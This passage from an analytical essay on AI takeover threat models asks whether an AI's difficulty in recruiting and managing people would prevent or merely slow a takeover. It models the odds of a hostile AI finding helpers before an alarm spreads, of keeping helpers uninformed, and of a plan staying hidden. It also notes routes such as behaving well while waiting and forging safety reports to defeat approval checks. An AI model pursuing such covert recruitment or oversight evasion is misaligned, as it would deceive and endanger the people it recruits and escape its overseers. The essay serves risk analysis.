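Other tasks show that workers may not know the purpose of their work. An automated system posted seven tasks that asked people to phone a public library and report the answers to a program. The callers couldn't tell what the answers were for. The purpose may have been innocent, but they wouldn't have known if it was harmful.

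A marketplace can make this harder. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to the 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52, only one of which the researchers judged harmless. The rest mostly involved fraud or other deception. However, the requests they caught were crude, and a careful AI could word its requests better. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a screening system would have to consider combinations of steps that each look harmless, and warns against generalising from one young platform.

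### Help from people who are attached to an AI

Devoted helpers would be useful to an AI because they work for nothing and may not ask what a job is for. The best-known example of large-scale attachment to an AI is the users who demanded GPT-4o's return after OpenAI withdrew it. In response, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

But the users were campaigning for something they wanted themselves, which is different from helping the model with a project of its own. The model also had no control over whether it stayed available. An AI that depends on people's affection can lose contact with all of them at once if its developer switches it off.

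People who are attached to an AI can also take serious risks. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man in England, told his AI companion that he planned to kill the Queen. It answered "That's very wise", and later told him he could do it. Police arrested him before he hurt anyone. Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime.

Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which agreed with him but might have agreed with almost anything. The case is therefore evidence that a companion can strengthen an intention somebody already has, but much weaker evidence that it could give a user a plan and get them to carry it out. A person in that condition would also be a poor helper for anything complicated, because the AI couldn't rely on him to follow instructions or stay unnoticed.

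### What delegation costs

An AI that works through people has to allow for the possibility that they will misunderstand instructions, do less than they promised, tell others what they are doing, or change their minds. A human principal has the same problems but can visit unannounced to check on them.

Misunderstandings are expensive when the agent can't see them. If it asks an inspector to check that the lid "fits", the inspector may try it on an empty housing and report that it does. A buyer on site would have pointed out that the lid has to fit with the circuit board inside, but the agent doesn't find out about the mistake until 2,000 housings arrive.

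Helpers can also exploit the distance by doing less than they promised. North Korea's organisers have sometimes answered resistance with threats, but they needed other people to deliver them in person. Greig reports that, according to the FBI, they paid people in the United States to go to laptop hosts' homes and to companies to intimidate them. An AI could presumably hire such people too, but it would then have more helpers to manage, and the new ones would be more dangerous.

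Talking matters most when the project is secret. Suppose each informed helper has a probability *p* of giving the secret away in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that *n* helpers keep it for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each helper has a 2% chance per year of revealing a secret, five helpers have a 74% chance of keeping it for three years, and a hundred have a 0.2% chance. The 2% is invented, and real helpers influence each other, but five helpers would still be much more likely than a hundred to keep the secret even if the true figure were quite different. A hostile AI's chance of staying hidden therefore depends heavily on whether it needs two laboratory assistants or a factory's workforce.

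Keeping most of the helpers uninformed makes *n* smaller, but it requires dividing the work into pieces that reveal nothing, and somebody has to fit those pieces together. If an AI does this from written reports, it may not notice that two pieces don't fit.

People can do damage by changing their minds, even if they don't betray anyone. At least 55 people said they would come to the AI Village event and didn't, probably because they were busy. An employer can reduce this risk by paying wages and offering jobs people would hate to lose, as Andon Labs did for the staff of its AI-run shop. An AI acting alone would find it harder to offer secure employment, though North Korea's helpers stayed without that security.

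### Watching many helpers at once

The best reply in defense of the workaround view is that an AI could supervise people more closely than any human manager. It could write to a thousand helpers every ten minutes, remember everything they had said and compare their stories, which a foreman can't do even with ten workers. Continuous instructions would also reduce misunderstandings, because an unsure helper could get an answer within seconds.

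People may not put up with an agent that messages them repeatedly. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a reporter who hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers through RentAHuman. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, which he wrote gave him "the ick". He might have delivered the flowers if the agent had written once and waited.

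Sending more messages also doesn't help if the answers are false. The agent could ask the inspector for a photograph of the lid on the housing, but an inspector who never went to the workshop can now generate one. Convincing fakes, which help an AI pretend to be a person, also help people deceive an AI that can't check in person.

The agent can hire a second inspector who doesn't know the first. Suppose that each would send a false report one time in ten, independently of the other. The chance that both reports are false is then one in a hundred. Whether this is worth another $600 depends on the order. If one batch in five is bad, and finding the fault before delivery saves $12,000, the second inspector saves an average of

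0.2 × (0.10 − 0.01) × $12,000 = $216

which is less than the fee. If the company needs the housings for a product launch and early warning would save $60,000, the average saving is $1,080, and the second inspector is worth hiring.

Human inspectors can therefore make up for some of what an AI loses by not being physically present. This works best when two strangers can check the same thing, such as a metal box, without learning anything important. It is riskier in a secret project, because each additional inspector might reveal the secret.

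Live video from a helper's phone would give an agent a better view than the helper's reports do, if the agent could interpret the video. The coat hanger suggests that the agents of June 2026 could not always do so. Newer models may well overcome this weakness, but a helper will still be able to point the camera somewhere else.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

We can't use these cases to estimate how often remote recruitment works, because failed attempts are underreported. Court records don't include the person who ignores a suspicious LinkedIn message, or the organiser who sends a thousand of them and gives up. The cases we hear about therefore make remote influence look easier than it is.

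Successful attempts that nobody has noticed are missing too, which makes acting through people look harder than it is. Freund found one hidden attack, but nobody knows how many other helpful volunteers might be waiting to carry one out. The North Koreans' helpers in court are the ones investigators caught, and those who stopped after a year may never be caught. We can't tell which of the two gaps is larger.

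The cases are more useful for showing what is possible. One real example of a stranger getting control of an important program by email shows that it can happen, however many other attempts failed.

Estimating success rates would require a record of everyone an operation approached, including people who did nothing. The IRA had something close to this by late August 2016, when, according to KETR, it had a list of more than 100 Americans it had been in touch with, including their political views and what it had asked them to do. Experiments with AI agents can record every attempt from the start. In one very small example, AI Village counted eight emails to venues, none of which led to a booking.

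## Whether the disadvantage would prevent an AI takeover or only slow it

The AI Village agents lost little when eight emails to venues produced no booking, because the venues had no reason to warn each other. A hostile AI might lose much more if its request frightened somebody. How much its weakness in dealing with people matters depends on what it needs from them, which varies widely across catastrophe scenarios.

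| Scenario | What people must give the AI | Effect of the limits view |
|---|---|---|
| A few unwitting helpers supply or mix something dangerous | The trust a firm gives any paying customer | Small |
| A large workforce or political movement acts for the AI | Loyalty or obedience from many people, for years | Large |
| The AI acts through computer systems | Almost nothing | Very small |
| People hand over authority willingly | A lot of trust, which they give freely | Small, and shrinking as they get used to the AI |

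Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI places an order by email, needs only a few unwitting helpers. An agent that can buy 2,000 metal housings already has most of the social skills this plan requires. The plan's success depends mainly on the science and on whether suppliers check what they are making.

Lee's arms factory needs a large workforce, and a coup would need political backing. In both cases the AI needs trust, presence and a recognised position at the same time, and needs them again with each new group of people.

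An attack through computer systems avoids most of this disadvantage, because an AI can gain access to a server without meeting anyone in person. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that most supposedly fast routes to catastrophe would be slow, but treats purely digital ones as the main exception. An AI can run trial and error on software quickly and in parallel, and might move money or reconfigure cloud services before anybody reacts. But people run the power stations and repair the servers, so an AI that gained control this way would still need them afterwards.

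People might also give up control without any attack, by coming to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it.

One plan can combine several of these routes. If an AI steals money through computer systems and uses it to hire people, the limits view applies to the hiring but not to the theft.

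### One alarm for everybody

Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time for help. Each approach has a probability *p* of success and a probability *d* of raising an alarm that reaches everybody and ends the attempt. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI tries somebody else. The chance that it finds a helper before the alarm is

*p* + *p*(1 − *p* − *d*) + *p*(1 − *p* − *d*)² + … = *p* / (*p* + *d*)

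If 2% of the people an AI writes to agree to help and 1% raise the alarm, its chance of recruiting a helper before the first alarm is at most 67%, however many people it contacts. The chance is 63.5% after a hundred people, and contacting a million more would add only about three percentage points. If the AI needs ten helpers before the first alarm, its chance is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

If each alarm stays private, however, a hundred attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, produce at least one helper 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a thousand almost always do. Holden Karnofsky's argument, which relies on hundreds of millions of AI copies, is therefore much stronger when warnings don't spread. When warnings do spread, extra copies mostly bring the AI to the same result sooner.

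Only the ratio of *p* to *d* matters, so halving the chance of an alarm helps the AI as much as doubling its persuasiveness. The table keeps *p* at 2% and varies the chance of an alarm.

| Chance of an alarm per approach | One helper | Ten helpers | A hundred helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

A workshop that turns down an order for housings doesn't warn other workshops, so *d* is very low for an AI whose request looks innocent. It is probably much higher for an AI that openly asks for help with a crime. The percentages are invented, but the pattern supports both Lee's view of large secret projects and Yudkowsky and Soares's view of plans that need only two laboratory assistants.

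In the model, *p* and *d* stay constant, but in practice an AI might learn from refusals, and people might become warier after hearing rumours. The model also leaves out the risk that someone who agrees to help will later report the AI, which makes large projects look easier than they are.

The assumption that an alarm stops everything at once matters most. If the AI writes to a thousand people on the same afternoon, it can expect about 20 helpers and 10 alarms before anybody has time to react. Those helpers may be enough for a job that takes a day, but not for building a factory. Somebody also has to collect the warnings and act on them. If ten workshop owners each delete a strange email, they haven't warned anybody. North Korea's IT workers kept finding American hosts even after investigators had searched the homes of earlier hosts.

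### How long AI will need people

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, debated self-sufficient AI with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). Cotra uses the term for AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing their own population if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

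The milestone matters because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. Some kinds of takeover don't require it, though. In a January 2026 post, Cotra considered it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable humanoid robots will take another 10 to 20 years after somebody builds one as capable as a person. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make the robots that factories already produce much more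 useful.

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on what the Taiwanese workers do, because automating that work is profitable. Otherwise, she said, the AI systems might be able to work it out themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

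The reply about training is convincing only where automation is profitable. Lee wasn't sure it would be in a chip factory, where he would expect machines to do most of the routine work already. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that there may be even less incentive to automate the many obscure industries that supply chip factories. The reply about trial and error doesn't depend on profit, but trial and error takes time. A chip takes weeks to pass through a factory, and even a cleverer engineer would have to wait that long to see whether a new setting worked.

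Lee's example is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI kills everyone at once, but it is weak against those in which the AI leaves people in their jobs. The AI doesn't need to have the Taiwanese engineers' knowledge itself as long as they keep coming to work.

Cotra also asked about an intermediate stage, in which a thousand people without special skills wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee agreed that, a decade or more before robots could replace them, people could keep an AI-run society going this way. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a machine jams, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra was imagining the thousand people working alongside millions of robots.

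The earpiece lets the AI act through a worker's body and supply the knowledge the worker lacks. An inspector wearing one could test the lid of a housing exactly as the AI wanted. But the earpiece doesn't give people a reason to obey, and Lee said he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. He may be right about people who know that a hostile AI is directing them. However, power station staff already follow instructions from managers they have never met, partly for their wages and partly because they need the electricity too.

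Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track the number. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group that it has coerced or won over.

Cotra expects industry's need for people to shrink in three stages, which she defines in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At adequacy, machines can make at least some progress in an industry with no humans. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the industry more than removing the people. At supremacy, the industry would produce more without people. By the time AI reaches supremacy in making chips, power and robots, she expects every country to depend on an automated military. A takeover would then be trivial if the AI systems attempted one, and their social skills would make little difference.

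### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to think that intelligence wouldn't be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment", and argue that its effects on the world depend on its power. Their newsletter of the same name adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

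The credit check in the housings order is such a limit, because a better model wouldn't give the buying agent any trade references.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but points out that they hire intelligent people. The blogger argues that turning intelligence into power also takes courage and goals, but that computers don't need courage, will get goals from people, and can hire both humans and other AI systems.

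An AI could hire people to provide the references, signatures and bodies it lacks, which is a good reason to think its external limits aren't fixed. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the limits are external, because hiring takes money and a legal position, and whoever lends these to the AI can usually take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore explains where an AI's power has to come from, but doesn't show that people will refuse to provide it.

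They also make a testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's success against professional fundraisers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is only weak evidence against this, because giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly harms the giver and may please them.

Dwarkesh Patel agrees that power comes mostly from authority and trust. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate, not because he schemes well. Patel still expects AI to gain power, but through business rather than scheming. He thinks firms run by AI will outcompete other firms by selling things people want. Such a firm gets its money, staff and legal position openly, without having to recruit conspirators.

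### What a delay is worth

Suppose the limits view is right that an AI would have to wait for permits, meetings and human helpers. Luuk simulated the effect of such waits on agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. Let *β* be the chance that an agent knows which hypothesis to test next, and *r* the share of all hypotheses that would be useful. An agent that doesn't know picks at random, so the chance that it tests a useful one is

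*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If useful hypotheses are rare, an agent with *β* = 0.9 finds them nearly nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. In a simulated digital setting, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the less intelligent one. That ratio fell to 2.8 after Luuk added steps that needed authorisation.

For example, suppose a human team needs 90 days to plan a factory and an AI needs 10, making the AI nine times as fast. If both must then wait 30 days for a permit, the team takes 120 days and the AI takes 40, so the AI is only three times as fast. Luuk concludes that required approvals slow the most capable systems disproportionately. Approvals do shrink the AI's relative lead, but both sides wait the same 30 days and the AI still finishes first. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation works out the consequences of a theory and doesn't test real AI systems.

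Approval requirements can also stop a plan completely. If three officials decide separately and the AI has a 50% chance of convincing each, it has a one in eight chance of convincing all three. Luuk argues that such arrangements keep an AI from gaining critical authority by manipulating one person. The protection is weaker if all three officials rely on the same forged safety report.

A delay gives people more time to discover a plan. If they had a 5% chance of discovering it each month (a made-up figure), they would discover a three-month plan 14% of the time and a two-year plan 71% of the time. This calculation assumes that there is something to discover. For the first two years of the XZ Utils attack there was no hidden code to find, and an AI that behaved well while it waited would give people just as little to discover.

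People could also use the extra months or years to tighten checks on suppliers of dangerous materials, learn to give AI systems safer goals, or switch off a suspicious system. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that if advanced AI does only a small part of the world's thinking for a long period, people will get experience in dealing with its attempts to gain power.

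But AI systems also become more capable during a delay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a gap between two quantities. In simplified notation,

*G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

where *A* is what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C* is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. A delay helps if *C* grows faster than *A* while it lasts. Nobody has a unit for measuring either, so the formula can't put a value on an extra year.

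The need for human workers also protects people only until AI can do without them. On Cotra's forecast, that may happen within about ten years, while Lee's median is about fifty. Cotra and Lee could therefore agree about how badly an AI gets on with strangers and still disagree about how much safety this provides. Ten years may be long enough to make AI systems safer if people are already working on it, but it is too short to treat the AI's social disadvantage as a permanent defence.

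### Authority that people hand over

Everyday use of AI could remove the disadvantage sooner, without the AI deceiving anybody. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest adopters, rather than the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, many without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

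Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates how much people depend on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. All these figures are too old to describe current use. They also measure how often people consult AI, whereas a takeover would depend on how often people let it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore the answer.

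An AI agent that only gives advice can gradually end up making the decisions. A purchasing manager may read its first fifty recommendations closely, skim the next five hundred and then approve the rest without opening them, while still holding formal authority over purchases.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence, but that they can lose it at a less important level without losing it at a higher one. A company that lets an agent choose its suppliers has given up some control over purchasing, but it still sets the agent's budget and can switch it off. The danger is greater if many companies and government departments give up control like this at once, and each finds that it can't compete without its AI.

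A forum post, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, argues that even completely solving the technical side of AI safety wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment. Grace writes that AI systems may have no legal rights and their earnings may go to their owners, so becoming useful wouldn't automatically make them powerful. But she sees a constant risk that persuasive AI systems could get people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

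Long service could also give an AI agent the advantages that the limits view attributes to humans. An agent that has bought housings from the same workshop for five years has learned who approves discounts, which month the painting firm is always late, and what the sales manager means by "no problem at all". The workshop trusts it because it has always paid on time. If the company then switches the agent off, the employee who takes over may have the old emails but is a stranger to the workshop. The company can avoid this by keeping an employee in regular contact with the workshop, but it then has to pay for some of the work that the agent was supposed to save.
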